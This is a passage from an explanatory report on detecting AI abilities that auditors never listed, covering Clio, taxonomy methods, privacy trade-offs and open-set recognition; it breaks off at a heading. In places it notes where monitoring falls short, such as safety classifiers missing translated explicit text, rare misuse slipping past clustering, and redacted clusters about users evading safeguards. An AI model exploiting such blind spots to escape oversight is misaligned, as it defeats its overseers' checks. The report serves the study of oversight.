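Clio's best-known result comes from a test of its whole process. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, then had Claude invent narrower topics within each and generate 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio recovered the right broad category for 94% of the conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's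 reluctance to write or discuss such material.

Clio built the small clusters in this test without help, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories, and it only had to assign each cluster to one of them. A conversation about any other subject would still have ended up in one of the 20. So the 94% is good evidence that Clio can group and sort conversations about subjects the researchers chose in advance, but it doesn't measure how often Clio would reveal a new subject.

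In a fairly simple test of discovery, one team could hide a few dozen conversations showing an odd ability among 100,000 ordinary ones. A second team, knowing nothing about the hidden conversations, would look through Clio's output for anything unusual. The teams could repeat this with fewer hidden conversations each time until the second team stopped finding them.

The accuracy figures also apply only to facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns in its appendix against citing them for facets that require Claude to judge how a model behaved, but an auditor looking for unexpected abilities would need facets of roughly that kind.

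### Has Clio found any unknown unknowns?

Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted. In October 2024, for example, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff had tested for risks beforehand but expected to have missed some, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped staff refine safety measures, understand the harms better and act against some accounts. Their account of the launch gives no example of an unforeseen harm.

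In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Some led to further checks and the removal of accounts. Most of the activity removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited, so Clio had found new instances of a known problem.

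Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to object, but staff investigated the cluster and found a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clio also helped staff find gaps in existing safety classifiers by showing clusters that Claude rated as concerning but the classifiers seldom flagged. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which is a case of what this report calls a category with an inadequate test.

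All of these are unexpected uses of abilities Claude was already known to have, such as writing keywords and translating. The published cases show that clustering can reveal what people are doing with known abilities, especially when they do it on a large scale. They don't yet include a clear example of Clio revealing an ability that nobody knew a model had.

### Rare uses

There are several places where a rare use can drop out of a system like Clio. The first is the sample. If a use occurs once in every 200,000 conversations, the chance that a sample of 100,000 contains no example is

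$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61,$$

or about 61%.

The second is k-means, which puts every conversation in some cluster. Suppose three conversations about unmasking columnists land in a cluster of 150 about newspaper writing. If Claude reads 20 of the summaries to choose a title, it has about a 65% chance of missing all three. Even if it reads one, it is instructed to describe what the conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can group rare, outlying topics poorly.

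The third is the minimum size. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few users. The first Economic Index similarly counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This table shows how a minimum of 15 conversations affects a use that occurs once in 200,000 conversations. It assumes the best case, in which every example ends up in the same cluster with nothing else in it, and ignores the rule about accounts.

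| Conversations sampled | Chance of no example | Chance of at least 15 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 61% | practically 0 |
| 250,000 | 29% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 3,000,000 | practically 0 | 53% |
| 5,000,000 | practically 0 | 99% |

A sample of a million conversations would therefore almost certainly include the use, but it would almost certainly not appear in the results. At a hundred million conversations a week, it would happen 500 times a week.

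Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes when it runs Clio for safety purposes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. This removes the third obstacle but not the other two. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Repeating the process with new random choices is of limited help. Anthropic notes in an appendix that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a small group might appear in one run and not in the next. An analyst who saw it only once would have to work out whether it was a real pattern or an accident of the clustering. Statistical methods can estimate how much a sample has missed, but they need counts of the rare items, which a minimum cluster size removes.

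### Asking a language model to write the list

Another bottom-up method has a language model write the taxonomy instead of clustering embeddings. In TnT-LLM, which Wan and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, the model first summarizes each conversation. It then proposes a list of categories from one batch of summaries and revises the list after reading each new batch. The method doesn't depend on an embedding network's measure of similarity, and in principle one strange conversation could be enough for the model to propose a new category.

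Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, applied TnT-LLM to 182,330 WildChat conversations and obtained 28 topics and 455 subtopics. A conversation could have several labels. This improves on Clio, which assigns each conversation to one cluster, because Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. But there are about 400 conversations for every subtopic, so most oddities must share a heading with more ordinary requests. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, conversations longer than 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) and users with fewer than ten interactions. These choices were sensible for building a set of questions about trends, but an auditor would worry about losing the long conversations, where a model has the most room to do something unusual.

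Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people agreed with the labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For topics, the model's labels had a kappa of 0.617 with people's, compared with 0.581 between people. The model labelled topics about as well as a person, but people often disagreed about where a conversation belonged. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether a transcript fits an existing category.

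Once a list of categories exists, people often use it as a closed taxonomy. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, merged categories that TnT-LLM had produced from WildChat with others chosen by product managers. A model then sorted office workers' requests into the combined list. The WildChat categories were built bottom-up, but from other people's conversations with a different chatbot. If office workers were using Copilot for something that WildChat users never tried and the product managers hadn't thought of, the merged list would have no category for it. The study also classified only one randomly chosen prompt per conversation, with three others as context, so it could easily miss an unexpected use that came up briefly in a long conversation.

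Newer systems make it easier to keep revising a taxonomy. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), for example, has several language-model agents build and refine one together. Better revision would help with outdated categories, but someone still has to decide when to rerun the system.

### What stronger privacy costs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a description of something only one person did can identify that person. Discarding small clusters helps protect users' privacy, but it may also remove the only evidence of a new ability.

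*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on 3,000 artificial conversations. Mehta planted traceable strings in them, such as invented email addresses, then clustered the conversations and produced summaries that quoted examples. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like personal information. This stopped the leaks but cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32.

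The published clusters contained 93% of the planted strings. Mehta had scattered the strings at random, so these clusters probably contained about 93% of the conversations too. The rule therefore removed two fifths of the clusters but only a small fraction of the conversations. Some of the lost clusters may have been fragments of larger subjects, since the data covered only 24 topics. Real conversations are much more varied, so more of the clusters lost from them would presumably be distinct subjects. Quoting users was also an unusually risky way to write summaries, and Mehta notes that summaries made from keywords avoid copying private text.

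Clio's protections rely partly on Claude following instructions to omit private details, and nobody can prove that it always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google Research with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. The idea is that the published results should be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. Formally, let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $E$,

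$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is normally tiny.

Urania achieves this in stages, first finding the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. From each remaining cluster it samples conversations, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A language model then writes a summary from these keywords, without access to the conversations. The total privacy loss, $\varepsilon$, is the sum of the losses from the centres, the sizes and the keywords.

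The guarantee strictly limits what anyone can learn about a rare use. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, and the chance of a summary mentioning the unmasking of columnists is one in a million when no conversation involves it. One such conversation can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million, because $e^1$ is about 2.7. With ten, the limit is $e^{10}$ in a million, or about 2%. With 14, the guarantee no longer imposes any limit. A better algorithm can't exceed these limits while keeping the same guarantee, because differential privacy means hiding the effect of a single conversation.

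The keywords also limit what the summaries can include. If the list includes "newspapers" and "writing style" but nothing about identity, the best available summary is that users discussed the style of newspapers. Liu and colleagues offer ways to draw the list from the conversations themselves, so it can adapt to new subjects, but a word must appear often enough to pass another privacy filter. Noise can also push an empty cluster past the size test. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, and an auditor may end up investigating a use that never occurred.

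These limits mostly affect outside researchers, who generally can't look at small clusters as Anthropic's own safety staff can. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations using only descriptions and counts that Anthropic gave them. Anthropic redacted or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study, but these included any that described how users had got around its safeguards, which would have especially interested an auditor.

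Anthropic then gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This is a reasonable way to protect users, but it will make the published data even less useful for finding rare abilities. A company could reduce this conflict by letting a few vetted outsiders look at small clusters on its premises, under the same restrictions as its safety staff.

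### Logs of agents

These methods mostly treat a record as a conversation about one thing, which is becoming less realistic as people give models long jobs to carry out alone. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It has also begun to study agents separately. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

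An agent may search the web, write a program, run it and fix the errors, all in one session. A summary of the whole session is likely to omit most of these steps, but labelling each step separately can hide what they achieved together. According to the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Claude Code breaks work into small requests to the model, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. If an agent identified an anonymous writer by analysing style, searching the web and comparing documents, the log might contain three unremarkable tasks and no record that the writer had been identified.

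*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that keeps both the steps an agent takes and their order. The system makes an embedding for each step and sorts the steps into a tree of categories. An analyst can then treat a session as a sequence of categories and look for unusual sequences. This could in principle reveal a new combination of familiar abilities, although Dar built Taxi mainly for debugging, such as catching agents that repeat an unnecessary step thousands of times.

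Taxi's simplest method uses k-means and puts each new step in the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of step gets an old label. A newer option gives a model the category definitions and lets it answer "none of these", or leaves a step unassigned if the model isn't confident enough. This makes an open taxonomy possible, provided the model can recognise when nothing fits and someone reads the unassigned steps. Dar describes this option as experimental and hasn't yet tested it across the full system. Dar also warns that agents' behaviour may change over time, leaving an old taxonomy out of date for new data.

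Taxi also keeps the full text of every step and lets people search it. If someone discovers a new ability in November, an analyst can check whether agents were already using it in October. Clusters alone wouldn't allow this, because the October categories would have no name for it.

### What people ask for and what a model can do

Even a perfect taxonomy of usage would describe only what people have asked models to do. Before 2022, few people added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, so logs from that time would have contained little evidence of how much the phrase helped.

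The Economic Index itself contains some evidence of a gap between usage and ability. In 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, who reported that AI could do a higher share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. Anthropic offers other explanations, including that not everyone in an occupation does every task and that people can be wrong about what AI can do. Still, some of the difference may be work that Claude could do but people don't give it.

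Usage data can also make a model look more capable than it is. Handa and colleagues point out that a basic omelette recipe may count as use of AI for a cook's task, though it doesn't demonstrate culinary expertise. They also looked for 35 occupational skills in Claude's replies and found that active listening was the second most common, which they attribute to Claude's habit of rephrasing requests and asking questions. This reflects a propensity more than how well Claude listens. In general, logs record Claude's answers but often not whether they were right.

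O\*NET catalogues human work, so it is likely to be weakest on abilities that people lack, such as recognising a patient's race from an X-ray. Users are also least likely to think of requesting these abilities.

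## Can a classifier tell that an observation fits none of its categories?

Most of the methods described so far assign every conversation to a category, even when none fits. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier can also answer "none of the known classes". Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 2013, and much of the work since has used photographs. The methods do fairly well when new items are common and look clearly different from the old ones, but an unlisted ability in an AI model may be rare and look ordinary.

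### Why an ordinary classifier always chooses something

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then assigns new items to the same classes. It usually computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier to sort transcripts into four categories: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and autonomous operation. The classifier then receives a transcript in which a model identifies an anonymous columnist, and it scores the categories −1, −2, 3 and 0. It therefore assigns persuasion a probability of 93%, perhaps because newspaper columns often contain persuasive writing.

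That figure means persuasion fits much better than the other three classes, but persuasion may still fit poorly. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering all four scores by 10 points would not change the probabilities.

*Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem geometrically. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible items among the known classes. An item of a new kind therefore always falls in some known class's region, and the classifier often assigns that class a high probability.

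The probability can even rise as items get farther from every class. Suppose two classes sit at 0 and 2 on a line, and each score is minus half the squared distance to the class. An item at 1.2 has a 60% probability of belonging to the class at 2. An item at 10 is far from both, but its probability of belonging to that class is practically 100%.

A common remedy is to let the classifier abstain when its highest probability is low. Geng, Huang and Chen point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) that this still assumes a closed set of classes. Abstaining helps with an item that could belong to either of two known classes, such as a phishing email, which involves both hacking and persuasion. The classifier would not abstain on the transcript about the columnist, because its highest probability there is 93%.

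### Open space

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, restate the definitions that Scheirer and colleagues proposed. Each known example $x_i$ is a point in a space, such as the space of embeddings. Draw a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$ around each of the $N$ examples, and one very large ball $S_o$ around everything. *Open space* is the part of the large ball that none of the small ones cover:

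$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} B_r(x_i).$$

Now let $f_y(x)$ be a function that is positive where the classifier recognises class $y$. In the simplest case it is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. For any region $A$, let $V_y(A) = \int_A f_y(x)\,dx$, which in the simplest case is the volume inside $A$ that the classifier labels as $y$. The *open space risk* is then

$$R_{\mathcal{O}} = \frac{V_y(\mathcal{O})}{V_y(S_o)}.$$

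The denominator is the total volume that the classifier labels as $y$, and the numerator is the part of that volume in open space. On a flat map, for example, a classifier might label 40 square kilometres as "persuasion" although only 10 of them are near any known example. Its open space risk is 30/40, or 0.75. If the auditor shrinks the region to 12 square kilometres, of which 2 are in open space, the risk falls to about 0.17.

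A classifier could keep this risk very low by recognising almost nothing. The objective therefore has two parts:

$$\arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f) \right\}.$$

$R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the empirical risk, a measure of the mistakes on the labelled examples. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the classifier can use, and $\lambda_r$ is a constant that sets how much those mistakes matter. The auditor looks for the function that classifies most of the known examples correctly while assigning a known category to little of the space far from them.

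Geng and colleagues call the definition of open space risk qualitative, because nobody knows in advance where the unknown classes lie. The formula counts every part of open space equally, but new abilities may be concentrated in a small part of it. They may also lie inside one of the small balls, which the formula doesn't count as open space. The formula also depends on the radius $r$, which has to be chosen.

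### How open is the problem?

*Openness* describes how many of the classes a system meets in use were missing from its training. Geng and colleagues define it as

$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}| + |C_{TE}|}},$$

where $|C_{TR}|$ is the number of classes in training and $|C_{TE}|$ the number at test time, including the known ones. With 10 known classes and 20 at test time, openness is $1 - \sqrt{20/30}$, or about 0.18. If nothing new appears, it is 0. The formula corrects an earlier version with a third term, which could produce a negative result.

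Researchers can calculate openness because they create the unknown classes themselves, by hiding some of the labels in a finished dataset. An auditor would need to know how many unknown classes there are, which is what the audit is meant to find out. For an auditor with ten categories, openness is 0.18 if ten abilities are missing from the list and 0.57 if ninety are. Openness also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities, and it doesn't account for how often each one occurs.

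### From "unknown" to a new category

Items marked "unknown" are of little use until someone examines them. In what Bendale and Boult call *open-world recognition*, the system gives each item either a known label or the temporary label 0. People then examine the items labelled 0 and name any new classes they find. When a new class has enough labelled examples, the system adds it to the classifier, preferably without retraining everything. The clerk who reads the "other" entries every week and adds an option to the complaints form follows the same process informally.

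Their method for doing this, Nearest Non-Outlier, is simple enough to follow by hand. It extends a classifier that represents each class by the average of its examples and assigns every item to the nearest average. The extension adds a maximum distance, $\tau$. For an item $x$ and a class with average $\mu_i$, the score is

$$\hat{f}_i(x) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{m}{2}+1\right)}{\pi^{m/2}\,\tau^m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\left\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \right\rVert\right).$$

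$W$ is a matrix, learned from the training data, that compresses each item to $m$ numbers so that members of the same class lie close together. The double bars give the distance between the compressed item and the compressed average. The fraction in front, 1 divided by the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball of radius $\tau$, is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the decision. The score is positive if the item is closer than $\tau$ to the average. The item goes to the class with the highest score, or gets the label 0 if no score is positive.

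For example, suppose each transcript is a point on a map, the average for hacking is (0, 0), the average for persuasion is (8, 0), and $\tau$ is 5. A transcript at (3, 0) is 3 from hacking, so the bracket equals 0.4. It is 5 from persuasion, which gives 0, so the label is hacking. A transcript at (4, 6) is about 7.2 from both averages, so both brackets are negative and the transcript goes into the unknown pile. So do transcripts at (5, 7) and (3, 8). A person reads all three and names the class "identifying writers", and the program stores their average, (4, 7). The next transcript, at (5, 5), would previously have been unknown, but it is 2.2 from the new average and gets the new label.

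The choice of $\tau$ matters a lot. The researchers hid some of the training classes, treated them as unknown, and chose the value that gave the best results. They tested the method on ImageNet photographs, using image features that are long outdated. In the largest test, the system was trained on 500 classes and then given images from another 500 that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was almost 74% higher, in relative terms, than the ordinary classifier's. But the researchers supplied the correct labels whenever they added a new class, so the experiments didn't test whether people could make sense of the images marked as unknown.

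Bendale and Boult also warn that putting a threshold on softmax probabilities doesn't control open space risk, because these probabilities don't reliably fall as items move away from the known examples. In their test, such a threshold performed about as badly as no threshold. They prove that for suitable functions, which do fall with distance, some threshold reduces the risk to zero, but at that threshold the classifier may generalize poorly or not at all. In the example above, an auditor who set $\tau$ close to zero would never mistake a new ability for hacking, but would also mark nearly every ordinary hacking transcript as unknown.

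### Unfamiliar is not the same as new

*Novelty detection* determines only whether an item is new, without assigning it to a class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class, "normal". The analyst still has to choose a distance measure and a threshold.

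Novelty detection also assumes that the training data contain only normal items. This assumption is dangerous for an auditor who uses last year's logs as the reference. If models were already identifying writers last year, the detector will learn to treat that as normal.

An item can be unfamiliar in two ways. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a frog presented to a classifier whose only categories are cats and dogs. The frog is truly novel because neither category is correct. A photo of a cat in heavy rain may also look unlike anything in the training data, but "cat" is still correct. Researchers call this second case *covariate shift*.

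Common detectors confuse new categories with changes in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine detectors and found that they were better at spotting familiar objects in a changed style, such as drawings, than photographs of new kinds of object, when both were similarly far from the training data. The detectors reacted strongly to changed style even when they ran on an untrained network with random weights. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains why this happens. Many methods measure whether an item produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, and neither is the same as belonging to a new class. The features come from a network that learned to separate the known classes, so it may have discarded the information that would distinguish a new one.

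### Finding the new categories as well

A detector leaves the auditor with an unsorted set of unknown items. Generalized category discovery also tries to sort them. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines the task for a collection of images, some of which have labels. The others may belong to the labelled classes or to new ones, and the program has to put every image in a class.

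The method starts with a network already trained on many unlabelled photos. The researchers train it further to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture, and to two pictures with the same label. They then run a modified k-means in which labelled images always stay in the cluster for their class, while unlabelled ones can join any cluster, including extra clusters reserved for new classes.

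This clustering needs to know the total number of classes, which the researchers estimate separately. They run k-means with different numbers of clusters and keep the number that best reproduces the known labels. The results varied widely between collections:

| Images | Accuracy, known classes | Accuracy, new classes | Estimated classes | True classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (general objects) | 97.9% | 88.2% | 9 | 10 |
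| CIFAR-100 (general objects) | 76.2% | 66.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-100 (general objects) | 89.8% | 66.3% | 109 | 100 |
| Bird species | 56.6% | 48.7% | 231 | 200 |
| Car models | 57.6% | 29.9% | 230 | 196 |
| Pressed plants | 51.0% | 27.0% | 520 | 683 |

The method is good at telling a horse from a ship but much worse at telling similar plants apart. Detecting an unlisted ability that closely resembles a listed one is more like the plant task. The plant collection is also the one where some classes are much rarer than others, as they would be in a log of AI conversations, and there the estimate missed 163 classes.

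The known labels also determine what counts as a category. Vaze and colleagues note that labeling the cars by manufacturer, model or variant would be equally valid, and that each choice would give a different estimate of the number of classes. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) argues that the field has never settled what a category is. In an audit, a program that learns from labels as broad as "hacking" will therefore probably look for equally broad new categories. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) lists newer versions of the task for unbalanced data and for classes that keep arriving over time. Both would suit an audit better than the original.

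### Results on text and conversations

In *MOSLD-Bench*, Costache, Dragomir and colleagues (2026) tested topic discovery on about 960,000 texts in 12 languages, mostly news articles. For each language, they trained a small language model on four topics, then gave it three tests in turn, each including at least two new topics. An ordinary classifier scored zero on the new topics because it had no way to give the right answer.

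The discovery method starts with an *energy score*, which uses the same class scores as softmax but doesn't divide by their sum:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Higher energy suggests that the text is new. For the transcript about the columnist, the energy is about −3.1. If all four scores were 10 points lower, the energy would rise to 6.9, but the softmax probabilities would stay the same. Energy therefore reflects overall fit, which the softmax probabilities do not. The method treats the 15% of texts with the highest energy as outliers, groups them with k-means, extracts keywords from each group, and retrains the classifier on the enlarged list.

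In Arabic, it correctly classified 84.5% of texts on the topics new to the first test, but only 25.4% of those on the topics new to the third. In English, the figure fell from 45.5% to 23.9%, and in Romanian it stayed below 5%. These tests were also much easier than an audit would be. Three of the seven topics in the first English test were new, so it made sense to flag 15% of the texts. In a log of 100,000 transcripts, the same rule would flag 15,000, no matter how few showed anything new.

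Costache and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to find the new topics in French and Turkish. It did worse than their method, and for Turkish it immediately proposed nearly the complete original list of topics. They suspect that it had memorized the list in training. This could also mislead an auditor, because a language model that proposes "cyberattack" and "bioweapons" as new categories could be repeating published lists of AI risks from its training data, even if the transcripts contain nothing of the kind.

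*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) comes closest to an audit. It looks for unknown types of mistake in chatbots' replies, such as ignoring a request or contradicting common sense. A language model first summarizes each conversation, with attention to signs of an error. The researchers withhold the list of error types from the model so that the summaries won't repeat it. Small neural networks then embed the conversation and the summary, and a program clusters the results, allowing a conversation to belong partly to several clusters. Finally, a language model writes a definition for each new type.

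The researchers hid between a quarter and three quarters of the error types during training. On two collections of artificial conversations, the system correctly classified between 22% and 39% of the errors of hidden types. On a smaller collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, it correctly classified between 50% and 68%. GPT-4o mostly did worse, even though its prompt defined every type, but it came close in a few settings. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the known types, often answered "No Error Found" when given an error of a hidden type. Both models are old, and current ones might do better.

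Some of the definitions were good. For a hidden type called "Antisocial", the language model wrote a definition of "Disrespectful" behaviour that was more detailed than the original. But Petrak and colleagues made the task easier than it would be in practice, because every conversation ended in an error and the system had to be given the total number of error types. They also suggest requiring a minimum number of conversations before creating a new type, which would hide rare discoveries, as Clio's minimum cluster size does.

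Unlike these small classifiers, large models can recognise things that aren't on the list they were given. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) makes this point about models that handle both images and text, which may recognise a concept from a description in words even if it is missing from the predefined labels. Similarly, a language model reading an auditor's transcripts has presumably learned what identifying an author means, even if the auditor's four categories don't include it. It could name the ability if the auditor allows "none of these" as an answer and asks for a description. This is less likely to work for abilities that people have never described.

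### What no algorithm can guarantee

Better algorithms will not completely solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a program that learns only from known classes can reliably detect items from unknown ones in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their set-up, a fraction $\pi$ of the test items come from unknown classes and the rest from known ones. The program sees $n$ labelled examples $S$, all from known classes, and an algorithm $A$ turns them into a classifier $A(S)$. Let $R_D(h)$ be the average cost of the mistakes that a classifier $h$ makes on a particular mixture $D$ of known and unknown items. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm satisfies

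$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every mixture under consideration, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough examples the classifier should do almost as well as the best one available, whatever the unknown items turn out to be.

If the data can be any mixture of observations from known and new categories, no algorithm can tell that an observation fits none of the known ones, except in trivial cases. One reason is that a known category and a new one can produce the same observation. For example, a transcript that contains a summary of an unsigned column and the columnist's name could show ordinary literary knowledge, if the model remembers the column, or an ability to identify writers by their style. The best label depends on how common the new ability is and which transcripts it produces. The training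 examples contain no information about either, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

Even when known and unknown items never overlap, detection is not learnable under some fairly ordinary conditions. For one standard type of neural network, it becomes learnable only if the number of possible items is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but there are too many of them for that to help much in practice.

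Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the known classes in both subject and style. They find theoretical support for several popular detectors, including one that uses energy scores, but conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere. An auditor would therefore need to test a detector on the kind of transcripts it will be used on, since a good result on photographs or news articles may not carry over.

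### What would an audit classify?

While each of these studies had a fixed kind of item to classify, such as photographs or news articles, an auditor has to choose what to classify. One option is whole transcripts, but an ordinary embedding of a transcript mostly reflects its subject and wording, and new wording isn't a new ability. If a user asks for a routine hacking exercise in Welsh verse, a detector will probably flag the transcript, even though the task is already on the list and only the style is unusual. A detector can also miss a new ability when the wording is familiar. A request to summarize a newspaper column looks like thousands of others, and if the model recognizes who wrote the column, the name may add only two words to the reply.

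The auditor could instead classify the tasks that people give the model. This would show which requests have no category but, like a Clio summary of what the user wanted, would miss anything the model did without being asked. It would probably be better to classify descriptions of what the model accomplished. For the newspaper column, the description might be "summarized the text and correctly named its unsigned author". However, someone has to check that the model named the right author, and whoever writes the description has to notice that naming the author was remarkable.

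A third possibility is to treat a model's scores on many tests as a single observation and look for models with an unusual pattern. For example, a model might be much better at analysing style than its other scores would suggest. *CAPTA* (2026) does something comparable to identify the language model behind an AI agent. It compares the agent with stored "fingerprints" of known models and can report that the model is not among them. An auditor could use an odd pattern of scores to decide where to look, but the pattern can't directly reveal an ability that affects none of the tests. It is also harder to establish what is normal for models than for transcripts, because there are far fewer models.

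### Rare abilities and false alarms

Suppose that 20 transcripts in a log of 100,000 show an unlisted ability, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 1% of the others. That would be very good compared with the results above. The detector would find 19 of the 20 but also flag about 1,000 ordinary transcripts, so fewer than 2% of the transcripts it flagged would show the ability.

The results for CAPTA show how hard it is to improve this. With 20 known models and 5 unknown ones, the researchers could make it reject fewer known models, but it then missed more of the unknown ones. The table shows what would happen if a detector of unlisted abilities had the same rates:

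| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | New transcripts found, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (invented example) | 1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 79.7% (as for CAPTA) | 1% | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 89.9% (as for CAPTA) | 5% | 18 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 94.5% (as for CAPTA) | 10% | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

This problem often isn't visible in published results because they report the AUC, as the X-ray researchers did, and the AUC doesn't depend on what share of the items are new. A detector gets the same AUC whether half of the transcripts are new or one in 5,000, though its alarms would be mostly right in the first case and mostly wrong in the second.

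The false alarms would overwhelm a system that had to act on every alarm automatically, but they are less of a problem for discovery, because an auditor needs to recognise only one good example to learn that an ability exists. In the invented example, an auditor who reads 100 of the roughly 1,019 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one real case, compared with about 2% for 100 transcripts from the whole log. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 85 hours, which a company could easily manage. But with a hundred million conversations a week, the same detector would produce about a million false alarms each week, and the company could read only a sample of the flagged transcripts.

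A second detector could reduce the number of flagged cases further. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 18 real cases and 10 false alarms would remain. But two detectors that react to strange wording will tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be much smaller.

### Has anyone tried this in an audit?

No published capability audit seems to use formal open-set recognition and measure how often it detects abilities outside its list. Petrak and colleagues come close, but they were looking for chatbots' mistakes. An unlisted ability is usually something a model does well, so it may appear in a conversation where nothing goes wrong. The "none of these" option in Rival's Taxi system and OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour in replayed conversations apply the same idea less formally.

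Improving a list of categories is a different problem from detecting that an observation fits none of them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* lists 14 broad abilities and 91 narrower ones, partly so that auditors can see what their tests leave out. Six of the 14 appeared in fewer than 2% of the research papers in its sample. But the list draws on the science of human thinking, so it probably shares O\*NET's weakness on abilities that humans lack.

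An auditor could fairly easily use the researchers' usual experiment. With twelve categories of labelled transcripts, the auditor would remove one category, train the detector on the other eleven, and count how many of the removed transcripts it marks as "none of these". Repeating this for each category would give twelve detection rates, and the ordinary transcripts would give the false alarm rate. The auditor should mix in the removed transcripts at a realistic frequency, such as 20 in 100,000. The results would probably still be too optimistic, because somebody had already thought of every removed category and recognised its transcripts.

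## Can open-ended testing find abilities that nobody listed?

Usage records and classifiers can reveal an ability only after it appears in a transcript. Open-ended testing may reveal one before any user asks for it, because a person or model keeps inventing new tasks and observing how the subject model handles them. The tasks aren't fixed in advance, but the person or model still has to think of them.

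### A model that invents the tests

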